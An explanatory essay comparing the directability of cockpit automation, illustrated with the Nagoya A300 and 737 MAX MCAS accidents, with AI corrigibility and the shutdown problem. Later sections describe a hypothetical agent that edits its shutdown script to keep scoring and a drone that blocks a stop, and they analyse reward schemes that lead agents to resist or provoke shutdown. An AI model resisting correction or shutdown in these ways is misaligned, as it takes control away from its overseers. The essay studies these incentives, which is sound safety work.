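# Cockpit automation that accepts redirection, as a case of the corrigibility problem

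## What directability and corrigibility mean

Directability is how readily a person can change what an automated system is doing while it runs. The term comes from research on how people share work with machines, much of it in airline cockpits. Corrigibility is an AI agent's disposition to accept correction, changed goals and shutdown from authorised people without working against them. That term comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both terms apply when somebody wants a running machine to do something else, but they were developed with very different machines in mind.

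### Four commands on one approach

In a hypothetical approach, an airliner is descending towards an airport with two parallel runways, and the autopilot is steering for the left one. Twelve miles out, the controller moves the flight to the right-hand runway, and the pilot enters the change. The controller then reports another aircraft below, so the pilot prevents the descent that the autopilot was about to begin. The approach resumes once the traffic has gone, but the aircraft overshoots the new runway's centreline and is slow to return. The pilot steers back by hand and presses the button that switches the autopilot off.

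A *redirection* is any command that changes a running task, and this pilot has given four kinds. Choosing the other runway sets a *new goal*, and the autopilot keeps working towards it. Forbidding the descent is a *veto*, which rules out an action but leaves the system running. Taking the controls is a *takeover*, after which the pilot does the autopilot's job, and pressing the button is a *stop*.

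Giving the machine a new goal requires the most change, because it must discard everything it computed for the old one. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report that proposed principles for cockpit design, Billings (1991) identified late switches to a parallel or converging runway as a particular problem. Field studies had suggested that automation reduced the crew's work when it was already light and added work, much of it reprogramming, during climbs and descents, when pilots were busiest.

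The same report lists vetoes as a separate requirement. Automation should dependably do what a pilot orders, and it should never do what a pilot orders it not to do. A machine can meet one of these requirements without the other. A typical autopilot has no general command for forbidding an action. The pilot forbids a descent by choosing a different altitude or flight mode, so the veto has to be entered as a new goal, and it holds only as long as the autopilot is deriving its commands from the setting the pilot changed.

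An *override* is a control input that overpowers the automation while it is still engaged. *Disengagement* is switching the automation off, so that it no longer moves the controls. The pilot on this approach did both, a few seconds apart. A factory robot can freeze where it stands, but an aeroplane in the air needs somebody flying it, so stopping its automation is safe only if someone takes over. Billings wanted automation never to permit a state in which "no one is in charge", and said this was why autopilots usually signal their disconnection with both a light and a sound.

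### Autopilots, modes and targets

An autopilot compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing and moves the control surfaces to shrink the difference. In its barest form, an altitude hold commands the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, according to

*u = k (h_sel − h)*

where *h_sel* is the altitude the pilot has selected, *h* is the actual altitude and *k* sets how hard the system corrects. Real autopilots add terms for the rate of climb and much else. The *selected target* is the number, heading or path that the pilot supplies. The *mode* is the rule currently in force: it determines which targets count and how the aircraft will reach them.

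The same input can have different effects, or none, depending on the automation's mode. Billings described one mode that allowed a descent at idle thrust without regard to safe minimum altitudes. He also described altitude capture, the function that levels an aircraft off at the selected altitude. Some high-performance aircraft approached that altitude so fast that pilots doubted the climb would stop, and intervened to slow it. The intervention was reasonable, but it disabled the function that would have levelled the aircraft.

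A takeover can be incomplete in the same way. In 1976 NASA's confidential incident reporting system received an account of a wide-body jet whose crew believed they were flying the landing by hand. None of them had noticed that the autopilot was still on, in a mode called control wheel steering, in which the pilot's movements of the controls command a rate of rotation instead of moving the control surfaces directly. The aircraft seemed to hang in the air ten to twenty feet above the runway, then touched down with its nose 14 degrees up and scraped its tail. Some airlines later disabled that mode on newly delivered aircraft.

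### Directability in the cockpit literature

The argument for directability starts from responsibility. Federal regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority because the pilot answers for the safety of the flight, and Billings took it as an axiom that the human operator must be in command. To command, the pilot must be involved in the operation, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which is possible only if it behaves predictably. Two further corollaries are that the automation must be able to monitor the pilot and that each element of the system must know the others' intent.

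He called the opposite condition insubordination, and he applied the term even to simple equipment. Some electronic engine controllers of the time cut an engine to idle when it overspeeded, whether or not the other engines were running, and the pilot could not disable this function. Such a controller was potentially insubordinate in his sense, although it had no representation of a pilot to disobey.

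The US Federal Aviation Administration later turned the axiom into a design rule. *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 human factors standard, requires automated systems to leave the user in command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. Under the same chapter, automation should not be able to veto the user's actions without a way to override it, unless the user has too little time to decide.

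Billings found no evidence that highly automated airliners had made flying less safe, and some evidence of improvement. He worried about a smaller set of accidents and incidents in which the crew and the automation had worked at cross purposes. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies to examine these cases more closely. Pilots described automation that was powerful, sometimes silent, and hard to direct when time was short. In the report's paraphrase, they asked "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and complained that there must be some way to get it to do what they wanted. Most of these breakdowns had no significant consequences, largely because skilled crews worked around them. But giving a command gets harder as events speed up, so a system that is merely awkward in cruise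 can be close to undirectable when the runway changes late.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduced the remedy to two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to step in. The two belong together, because a pilot who can't see that the autopilot is about to descend won't know to stop it. Redirection also has to be fluent, because a command that takes forty seconds to type may be useless at 800 feet.

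Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, treat directability as one part of joint work. In their account, people who coordinate well agree to work together, can predict and direct one another, and maintain shared knowledge. A directable party lets the others deliberately assess and modify its actions as conditions and priorities change. Klein and colleagues also want software agents to model their human partners' intentions, interpret signals of those intentions, and negotiate over goals when the situation shifts, which is much more than any autopilot offers. They concede that no automation then existing or in prospect could enter fully into the kind of agreement people make with each other.

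In one of its examples, ice builds up on one wing, and the autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without any outward sign. The crew learns of the trouble only as the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, so they take over late and the handover is rough. The autopilot accepts the takeover but doesn't warn the crew early enough that they will need to take over.

### Policy, reward and fixed objective

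Learned systems need a little more vocabulary. A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. An autopilot's policy is a set of equations that engineers wrote down. A robot's may be a neural network, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that turns camera images into motor commands. (Klein and colleagues use "policy" for something else, a rule that people impose on an agent from outside to bound what it may do.)

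A *reward* is a score for behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the usual way of training by trial and error, an algorithm adjusts the network until its behaviour earns a high score. Once in service, the system generally runs without the scoring. Its policy has been shaped by the reward, but may or may not contain anything like a calculation of it.

An objective is *fixed* if somebody set it before operation and the person in charge cannot change it through the system's inputs. The selected altitude is not fixed, because the pilot can change it by turning a knob. A delivery robot's objective would be fixed if its training rewarded it for reaching one loading dock and its makers gave it no input for any other destination. If a person shouted "the other dock," the robot's microphone would pick up the sound, but the robot would not treat it as an instruction.

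### Corrigibility and its conditions

The founding paper on corrigibility, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), concerns machines much more capable than cockpit automation. It considers agents that choose whichever action leads to the highest expected value of a *utility function*, a formula that scores outcomes. Such an agent will generally score higher by its present goal if it keeps pursuing that goal, which gives it a reason to avoid being changed. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI announced the paper's first release in *New paper* (2014), which presented corrigibility as a new problem area.

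A corrigible agent, on their definition, tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and must meet at least these conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers that they have broken.
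4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

An ordinary autopilot trivially meets most of the conditions on this list. It has no model of anyone's beliefs, so it does not deceive anyone, and it builds no successors. The third condition does have a cockpit counterpart in Billings's demand that control automation never fail silently. Soares and colleagues state that it is easy to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. It becomes difficult when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

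They wrote five narrower requirements for the shutdown button alone. The utility function must give the agent an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button. It must not give the agent an incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. The agent should have an incentive to build other agents only to the extent that those also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. This last requirement rules out the trivial solution of a machine that is easy to stop because it never does anything.

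The ban on causing a shutdown fits aviation badly. An autopilot that warns the crew it is running out of control authority, and so prompts them to switch it off, is doing what engineers in previous decades urged. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosophical critique of the usual arguments, drops this requirement for a related reason: it may be desirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic. He also replaces the button with a shutdown request of any form and specifies when the agent should comply. Soares and colleagues were guarding against a real danger, that an agent which scores well for being shut down might misbehave on purpose to get somebody to press the button. The two positions are compatible if the rule forbids the agent from creating a reason for shutdown but allows it to report one, though that distinction would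 be hard to write into a utility function.

Even shutting down can be complicated. If an agent is running heavy machinery on a building site, halting everything at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the half-finished structure first would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. Soares and colleagues left this problem open. Pilots would recognise it, because someone must take over the flying when they stop the automation.

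### The two ideas side by side

| | Directability | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks of the machine | Respond promptly and predictably to a changed task; show what it is doing and will do next; signal trouble early | Tolerate or assist alteration and shutdown; refrain from manipulation and deceit; repair or report broken safety measures; keep successors correctable |
| Who commands | The person working with the machine, such as a pilot; for Klein and colleagues, direction runs both ways | The programmers, who may be nowhere near the system when it runs |
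| What changes | A task in progress: a target, a route, a mode, who is flying | The goal itself, or whether the system goes on running |
| What the machine must represent about the person | For an autopilot, nothing beyond the inputs; for a "team player", the person's intentions and signals | In the hard case, that the programmers exist, that they may want a different goal, and that its own actions affect what they do |

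Directability and corrigibility differ in who gives the commands. A pilot can give the autopilot a new runway but can't change the equations that fly the aircraft there. The manufacturer's engineers can, and they are aviation's closest equivalent to the programmers in the corrigibility literature. Similarly, a user who tells a household robot to fetch a different cup is testing its directability, while a company that retrains the robot because it keeps breaking cups would be relying on its corrigibility if the robot were capable of objecting. Commands to stop the robot fall under both directability and corrigibility.

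A system can have either property without the other, so a good record on one is weak evidence about the other. An autopilot that makes pilots go through six menu pages to change the runway is poorly directable, but it is corrigible because it does nothing to stop its makers from redesigning the menu. Conversely, an AI agent might accept every new task immediately, as long as the tasks left its underlying goal unchanged, and still try to prevent retraining.

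The two fields also disagree, in effect, about where safety should come from. Klein and colleagues valued externally imposed rules partly because such rules do not depend on the cooperation of the components they govern. Nor does a disconnect button that cuts the autopilot's connection to the controls. Soares and colleagues doubted that external controls would keep working, because a sufficiently capable system may be very hard to correct unless it cooperates. They thought it unwise to build a system that would resist correction if it could, and compared penalties for bad behaviour to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. The engineers' approach is better for present cockpits, because a button that physically disconnects the autopilot is worth more than any disposition built into it. The alignment argument becomes stronger as systems gain ways to prevent the disconnection.

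Neither directability nor corrigibility makes a machine's actions good. Nayebi (2025) proved this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* for a simple one-round game between an assistant and a human who can switch it off. In that game, some ways of behaving satisfy the shutdown requirements but leave the human worse off on average, while others benefit the human but violate the requirements. Similarly, an autopilot can fly an aircraft into a hillside by descending to an altitude its pilot selected by mistake.

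### Ignoring, counteracting and resisting

Failed redirections look much the same to an observer because the machine carries on each time, but their causes differ enough to need separate terms.

A system is *ignoring* a command when its behaviour does not change, or changes too little, in response. This can happen without the system opposing the person. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a red cup when a person tells it to take the blue one, and it picks up the red cup anyway. The microphone may have missed the words, or the system may have received them but barely changed the movement because its training never required the arm to respond to commands in mid-reach.

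*Counteracting* is pushing back towards the old target against the person's input, without representing the person. In the altitude hold example, with 3,000 feet selected, suppose a pilot pushes the nose down without disengaging the hold and the aircraft descends to 2,900 feet. The difference *h_sel − h* grows to 100 feet, and the autopilot commands nose up. It pulls harder if the pilot pushes further. It would respond the same way to a downdraught that caused the same 100-foot loss, since the equation has no term for who or what caused the error. The flight-control function central to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes also pushed against its pilots without representing them.

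An agent is *resisting* when it acts to prevent or undo redirection because redirection would lower its score on its objective. For example, a software agent earns a point for each customer complaint it closes. It reads in the office calendar that an administrator will shut it down at five o'clock, works out that it can't close complaints once it is stopped, and edits the shutdown script so that the script does nothing. The agent needs no malice or fear of death to resist, but it has to represent the coming command, connect it to a loss of score, and have some means of interfering.

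Those requirements suggest how to tell ignoring, counteracting and resisting apart. A system that ignores a command should do so less when the command is louder or clearer. A counteracting system will respond to an equal push from a spring exactly as it does to a person's push. A resisting agent has no reason to interfere if obeying doesn't set back its own objective, and if it learns of the command in advance, it may interfere before anyone has pressed anything.

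## When cockpit automation worked against the pilot

### The trim mechanism

On 1 March 1985, an Airbus A300 descended on autopilot to 4,200 feet, the altitude its crew had selected, and the autopilot began to hold it there. The crew wanted to keep descending, so they pushed the control column forward without selecting a lower altitude. The aircraft descended at first, but then its nose rose to 10 degrees above the horizon, even though the crew had the elevator fully nose down. A later increase in thrust raised the nose to 24 degrees before the crew recovered. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a review of a fatal accident nine years later, lists this flight as a precursor because both involved the same mechanism.

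An airliner has two surfaces on its tail for raising and lowering the nose. The *elevator* is a hinged flap that responds quickly to the pilot's column. The *stabiliser* is the larger surface that carries the elevator, and on these aircraft a motor slowly tilts the whole surface. Pilots call this *trimming*. If the aircraft keeps tending to climb, trimming spares them from holding the column forward for an hour.

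Autopilots also trim the aircraft. On the A300-600, the autopilot first deflects the elevator to correct the altitude, and the trim system moves the stabiliser after a short delay, according to the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation's *Investigation Report 5x011-0/02* (2004). Normally this is the right response, because an aircraft that needs a prolonged correction is out of trim.

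It goes wrong when a pilot holds the elevator against an engaged autopilot. In the altitude hold described earlier, the correction is proportional to *h_sel − h*. The pilot keeps the aircraft below the selected altitude, so the difference never closes and the stabiliser keeps moving nose up. The net turning effect on the aircraft is roughly

*M = b s − a e*

where *s* is how far the stabiliser has moved nose up from its trimmed position, *e* is how far the pilot is holding the elevator nose down, and *b* and *a* are the effects of one degree of each. The aircraft stays on the pilot's path while *M* is zero, which requires *e = (b/a) s*. If the trim runs at *r* degrees per second, then after *t* seconds the pilot must be holding *(b/a) r t* degrees of elevator.

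Suppose, using invented numbers, that one degree of stabiliser has the same effect as two degrees of elevator, the trim moves the stabiliser at half a degree per second, and the elevator has 15 degrees of travel. The pilot then needs one more degree of elevator every second to counter the trim, and has none left after 15 seconds.

Until then the aircraft goes where the pilot points it, and the only symptom is that the column keeps getting heavier. Letting go makes things worse, because *e* drops to zero while *s* stays where it is, so the stabiliser takes full effect at once. Switching off the autopilot stops the trim from running any further but doesn't bring it back. The pilot has to know to do that separately.

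### Interflug at Moscow, 1991

On 11 February 1991, an Interflug Airbus A310 was making an automatic approach to Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the aircraft was at 1,550 feet when controllers told the crew to go around (abandon the approach and climb away). The crew reprogrammed the automation for the climb. The captain then pushed the control column forward to lower the nose, but the autopilot was still engaged and following the go-around climb, so it moved the stabiliser to raise the nose.

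A hard push would have disconnected the autopilot in most other circumstances. The NTSB (1994), the US accident investigator, described the logic of the closely related A300 in a letter three years later. About 33 pounds of force on the column disengaged the autopilot above 1,500 feet. Below that height, in the landing and go-around modes, no amount of force would disengage it. In those two modes, the thumb switches that pilots use for trimming neither moved the stabiliser nor disengaged the autopilot.

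The Moscow aircraft pitched up steeply and climbed through 1,500 feet. Above that height the exception no longer applied, and the autopilot disengaged, as the captain had presumably expected from the start. By then, unknown to the crew, the stabiliser was far out of position. Two more violent pitch-ups followed, and the aircraft slowed almost to a stall at the top of each climb. The crew then regained control, and everyone survived.

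Airbus responded to this and similar incidents in June 1993 with a service bulletin, which told airlines about new software for the A300-600. Above 400 feet, the software would disengage the autopilot at the same 33 pounds in the landing and go-around modes. Airbus reasoned that pilots closer to the ground would need only slight inputs to refine the approach. A similar bulletin covered the A310. But Airbus classed the A300-600 change as recommended, citing operational benefits and passenger comfort, and no regulator made it compulsory. China Airlines put it off until the computers needed other maintenance.

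### China Airlines 140 at Nagoya, 1994

Ten months after the bulletin, on 26 April 1994, one of the airline's unmodified A300-600s was approaching Nagoya at night with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. Thrust rose, and the aircraft levelled off and drifted above the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads down to the runway. The captain told him to disengage the go-around mode. The first officer pushed forward to get back down to the beam. While doing so he engaged the autopilot, but go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilot was set to climb while he was steering for the runway.

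The stabiliser began to move about three seconds later. It ran for 18 seconds by the NTSB's timing and went from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose up by the FAA's figures, or about 0.4 degrees per second. It stopped only because it had reached the end of its travel. By then the first officer was holding 9 or 10 degrees of nose-down elevator, and with the engines throttled back this was enough to keep the aircraft descending towards the beam. He also tried the trim switch to relieve the force on the column, but it did nothing because the autopilot was engaged.

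The crew had little chance of noticing that the autopilot was trimming the stabiliser. The stabiliser made a distinctive sound when a pilot trimmed it by switch, but not when the autopilot did. A wheel beside the throttles turned as the trim ran, but it was quiet and outside the pilots' forward view, and the flight deck was dark.

The autopilot came off at about 700 feet, with the stabiliser still at its limit. The aircraft had slowed, and its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was rising. This triggered alpha floor, a forerunner of fuller envelope protection that commands maximum thrust to prevent a stall. On an aircraft with engines slung under the wings, extra thrust also raises the nose. The captain took over at about 510 feet without knowing where the stabiliser was, and found that pushing the column all the way forward wasn't enough to counter the pitch-up.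 He then chose to go around after all, which added still more thrust. The nose reached about 53 degrees, the airspeed fell to 78 knots, and the aircraft stalled and crashed near the runway. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

Airbus had warned in its operating manual that a pilot who counteracts the autopilot will cause it to trim the other way, which may be hazardous in the landing and go-around modes. In the same manual, Airbus described the override as protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour, but it covered only the elevator, the weaker of the two pitch-control surfaces. The designers had assumed that no crew would push against an engaged autopilot for long.

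Investigators differed over what to emphasise. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) concentrated on the crew, who continued the approach with the go-around mode engaged, though it also recommended changes to the autopilot. The NTSB thought the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot pushed forward on the controls, or if an alert had warned the crew that the stabiliser was moving. Earlier incidents support the NTSB's emphasis. At Helsinki in January 1989, a different captain in an older A300 accidentally triggered the go-around levers at 860 feet and pushed forward, causing the trim to move against him. Better training alone is unlikely to prevent a mistake that separate crews keep making on the same family of aircraft.

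No part of the Nagoya aircraft had failed. Woods and Sarter found that designers described such accidents as crashes of "trouble free" aircraft. They rejected that description, as well as the opposite complaint that there was too much automation. In their evidence, automation was most likely to surprise a crew when it acted without having just been instructed to, when the crew misunderstood how it behaved in that situation, and when it gave weak feedback. The Nagoya crew faced all three conditions within half a minute.

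French authorities made the software change compulsory in August 1994 and gave airlines 24 months to install it. The NTSB also wanted a disconnection that worked at any altitude and in any mode, and an alert whenever the stabiliser moved. It cited American aircraft as a model, noting that their protections worked at every altitude and in every mode. Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in several ways, and some of those aircraft had column cutout switches, which cut the electrical trim command when the pilot moved the column against it. A later certification rule deals with what a pilot's override must do.

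### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service more than twenty years later, had column cutout switches, but one function was exempt from them.

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, moved the stabiliser nose down at high angles of attack when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that Boeing designed it to make the new aircraft feel and pitch like the previous 737, which was the basis for its certification. Pilots at a high angle of attack are usually pulling back, and MCAS was supposed to make that pull heavier. The designers inhibited a switch that stopped nose-down trim whenever the pilot pulled back while MCAS was active, because the switch would have disabled MCAS in the situation it was built for.

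This made the controls unpredictable for pilots. Pulling back on the control column stops a faulty autopilot from trimming the nose down, but it has no effect on the trim when MCAS is responsible. Barshi and colleagues point out that the pilot sees the same runaway in each case and can't tell which system is causing it.

Unlike the Airbus autopilots, MCAS acted on a false measurement on the accident flights. Its target was reasonable, whereas the autopilot at Nagoya had accurate measurements but the wrong target. On each flight MCAS took its angle of attack from a single sensor. When Lion Air 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor was reading about 21 degrees higher than the one on the other side, and it stayed that way until the recording ended. MCAS was designed to return the stabiliser to its original position once the angle of attack fell below a threshold, but this sensor's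 reading stayed high however far the nose dropped.

### One cycle, second by second

Indonesia's accident investigator reconstructed the flight in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). It gives the stabiliser position in units of one degree each. A reading of 0 means fully nose down, and lower numbers are always more nose down. The captain had just trimmed the aircraft back to 6.19 units when this sequence began:

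| Time (UTC) | What moved the stabiliser | Duration | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:25:40 | MCAS, nose down | 6 s | 4.67 units |
| 23:25:46 | Captain's trim switch, nose up | 7 s | not given |
| 23:25:54 | Captain's trim switch, nose up | 1 s | 6.27 units |
| 23:25:55 | Nothing | 5 s | 6.27 units |
| 23:26:00 | MCAS, nose down | about 6 s until interrupted | not given |
| 23:26:06 | Captain's trim switch, nose up | 6 s | 5.59 units |

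MCAS moved the stabiliser 1.52 units in six seconds, or about 0.25 units per second. The captain recovered 1.60 units in eight seconds, or 0.20 units per second. With the flaps up, MCAS ran the trim motor at its fast rate, while the pilot's switch ran it at its slow rate. The captain therefore had to hold his switch about a quarter longer than MCAS had run to undo an activation completely. On the second round he held it for about as long as MCAS had run, and the aircraft ended up two-thirds of a unit more nose down than before.

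Pressing the trim switch stopped MCAS immediately and reset it. If the angle of attack was still above the threshold five seconds later, the software issued a new command. KNKT traces this logic to an assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim. Under that assumption, and with a working sensor, a high angle of attack after five seconds would be a new event that needed a new response. With a stuck reading, MCAS was responding to the same event again, so the captain's override lasted only five seconds.

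Barshi and colleagues count 21 MCAS activations before the captain handed over control, and after each one he trimmed the aircraft back to a flyable state. He never told the first officer, who was busy looking for a checklist, about the trimming. Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed. A device that warns of a stall was shaking the captain's column throughout, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully aware of how much he was trimming.

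The first officer took control at 23:30:54 with the stabiliser at about 5.4 units. Six seconds later MCAS ran for eight seconds and moved it to 3.4. He trimmed against it for one second. Over the next 45 seconds or so, MCAS ran for 3, 8 and 4 seconds, and the first officer trimmed for 1, 4, 2 and 2. He also pulled on the control column, with recorded forces of 65, 82 and then 93 pounds, but this did not stop the stabiliser, which reached 0.3 units. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute when MCAS activated for the last time, about a second before the recorder stopped. All 189 people on board died.

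The logic limited how far one activation could move the stabiliser, but not the total movement. A single activation at low speed could command 2.5 degrees, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. In the final minute, the stabiliser moved about twice that over repeated activations. Boeing had rated the hazard of a false activation too low to require testing the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator, and it hadn't examined repeated false activations. It had also relied on federal guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds.

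### Two other crews

Another crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the night before with the same fault, and had landed safely. Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator quoted by Fortune (2018), said he would be very interested to know why one crew could cope and the next could not. Part of the answer is that the earlier crew used the two cutout switches behind the throttles, which remove all power from the trim motor, and trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

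The Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019, which killed all 157 people on board flight 302, showed the limits of that stop. Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS, and the crew had supposedly had refresher training on how to disable it. After MCAS activated twice, they moved the cutout switches, which stopped it but left the stabiliser well nose down. At that speed, the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too stiff to turn. They restored the electric power, apparently to trim with their thumb switches, and MCAS activated again. The Moscow crew had faced the same problem in the opposite direction, with the automation disengaged but the stabiliser still too far nose up from its earlier commands.

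### How the redesign breaks the cycle

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash, and Boeing rewrote the function before the aircraft returned to service. Each of the main changes removes a different step from the sequence in the table.

The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree by too much. A 21-degree gap, present from the take-off roll onwards, would have prevented even the first activation. However, a pilot with one bad sensor loses MCAS entirely, which is acceptable for a feature meant to make the aircraft handle like an older one.

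The second change limits MCAS to one activation for each high-angle event, even if both sensors give the same false reading. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS had already run for two seconds at 23:25:27, just before the table begins, and the captain had trimmed back to 6.19 units. Under the new rule, his correction would have stood and neither activation in the table would have followed, because the reading had never fallen and so no new event had begun.

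Boeing also capped the total movement. The column still doesn't stop MCAS, but MCAS can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column alone. In the earlier equation, the cap keeps *b s* below the maximum of *a e*. This change would have mattered most to the Lion Air first officer, who pulled hard and trimmed little.

### Was MCAS incorrigible?

In 2019 a contributor to an online forum on AI alignment argued that the MAX accidents were a small, real example of a corrigibility failure. The contributor reasoned that MCAS could, with a bit of a stretch, count as a specialised AI because it did a job that normally belongs to a pilot. Pulling the nose up did not switch it off, and it kept reactivating. The contributor contrasted it with a car's cruise control, which disengages when the driver brakes, returns to the set speed after the driver accelerates and lets go,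 and never overrides the driver. MCAS disregarded critical human input and contested control of the aircraft to reach its own target, behaviour the contributor compared with Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility.

MCAS ran only when the autopilot was off, contrary to the original claim that pilots had to disengage the autopilot to stop it. To stop it for good, they had to use the pair of cutout switches. The comparison with cruise control is also closer than intended. The captain's trim switch overrode MCAS only temporarily, just as pressing the accelerator overrides cruise control until the driver lets go. Drivers don't mind that cruise control then resumes, because they chose the set speed and can cancel it with the brake. The crew of Lion Air 610 had not chosen the MCAS target, and nobody had told them that they would need to shut the system off.

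The author also conceded the main objection, that the definition of corrigibility concerns programmers and MCAS would probably not have resisted a software update. Boeing did rewrite MCAS, as Airbus had rewritten its autopilot, and neither system did anything to prevent the change. At Nagoya, the correction came too late because of human decisions: the manufacturer had classed the fix as recommended, no regulator had made it compulsory, and the airline had postponed it.

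The inputs to MCAS are strong evidence that it did not resist its pilots. KNKT lists them as whether the aircraft was airborne, the flap position, the angle of attack, the pitch rate, the airspeed and the Mach number. The force on the column isn't among them, so a spring pulling with 93 pounds would have had the same effect on the stabiliser command as the first officer. The trim switches did affect MCAS, but it would have reset in the same way if a switch had jammed as when a pilot pressed it.

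MCAS's behaviour over time supports this. The 21 activations before the handover lasted between one and seven seconds each, averaging about four and a half seconds both early and late in the sequence. The captain could stop the last as easily as the first. A system that lost something by being interrupted, and could represent the person interrupting it, would have had a reason to try something different after the tenth time, but MCAS kept repeating one rule. Strictly speaking, it was ignoring the column and counteracting the trim switch.

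The word is still defensible, because a pilot with a few seconds to act can't check why the software is moving the stabiliser, and the stabiliser moves the same way whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on the diagnosis. Boeing could fix MCAS by comparing sensor readings, limiting the system to one activation per event and capping how far it could move the stabiliser. Those limits could work because the software would not try to get around them, whereas an agent with a stake in the outcome might treat each one as an obstacle.

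A reader on the same forum gave a more ordinary diagnosis, that this was a general user interface problem. In the reader's view, a request should always produce the effect the user wants, or the system should notice when it can't interpret the request and work with the user to repair it. That describes Nagoya better than MCAS. The A300's computers received two contradictory instructions from the same crew, a selected go-around and a hard push towards the runway, and had no way to alert anyone to the contradiction.

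The original argument also covers a future system that receives its updates remotely and checks them for security. According to that argument, the corrigibility failure would be complete if the check rejected a new algorithm as unacceptable. The rejection would certainly violate the first condition that Soares and colleagues set, since the programmers could no longer alter the system. But a check that blocks any code failing a fixed test is only counteracting. It would become resistance if the system rejected the update because it had worked out that its successor would pursue a different goal.

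## Why an agent with a fixed objective may resist correction

Suppose a delivery drone scores 10 points if its parcel reaches a certain roof and nothing otherwise, even if somebody stops it or sends it to a different roof. If the drone picks the action with the highest expected score, an action that makes the stop less likely has an advantage.

The drone doesn't need a survival instinct to resist correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that staying on is a step towards almost any goal, so a machine can have a reason to resist its off switch even if nobody programs it to preserve itself. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, had put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) applies the same reasoning to changed goals, since giving an agent a new goal is much like shutting it down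 and replacing it with a different agent.

Suppose an agent expects a score of *V* if it carries on undisturbed, there is a probability *p* of a stop that would make it lose all of *V*, and blocking the stop lowers its score by *k*. Blocking raises the agent's expected score when *pV > k*, but an autopilot doesn't make this comparison.

Thorstad points to a gap in the argument. An agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Blocking a stop may help deliver the parcel and still be the wrong choice once the agent weighs everything it values. He is right, so the argument applies most directly to an agent whose fixed objective contains nothing about the people in charge. The drone is such an agent by construction. We have to find out by experiment whether a trained neural network is one.

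### Paying an agent to accept a stop

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent when somebody stops it. Suppose again that reaching the goal is worth 10 and the chance of a stop on the way is even. Blocking the stop subtracts 1, and being stopped earns the agent *c*. If the agent does not interfere, its expected reward is *0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c*, or *5 + c/2*. If it blocks the stop, it gets 9. If it can also cause the stop without penalty, it gets *c* by doing so.

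| Payment *c* | Leave the stop alone | Block it | Cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9 | 12 |

The agent blocks the stop if the reward *c* is below 8. If *c* is above 10, the agent gains by being stopped, so it has a reason to provoke the stop. The decision stays with the person only if *c* is between 8 and 10.

That range narrows as the penalty for blocking shrinks. It runs from *10 − k/p* to 10, so if the penalty were 0.1 instead of 1, the reward for being stopped would have to fall between 9.8 and 10. The range also moves during the task. If a headwind cuts the drone's chance of reaching the roof to 60%, carrying on is worth only 6, and a reward of 9 that worked at take-off now gives the drone an incentive to be stopped.

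One way to keep up is to set *c* at every moment to exactly what the agent expects from carrying on. Soares and colleagues examined a version of this method, called *indifference*, in their founding paper. An indifferent agent won't give up anything to block a stop or to keep the stop button working, so if the button breaks and repairing it takes effort, the agent leaves it broken. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary, the method can at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

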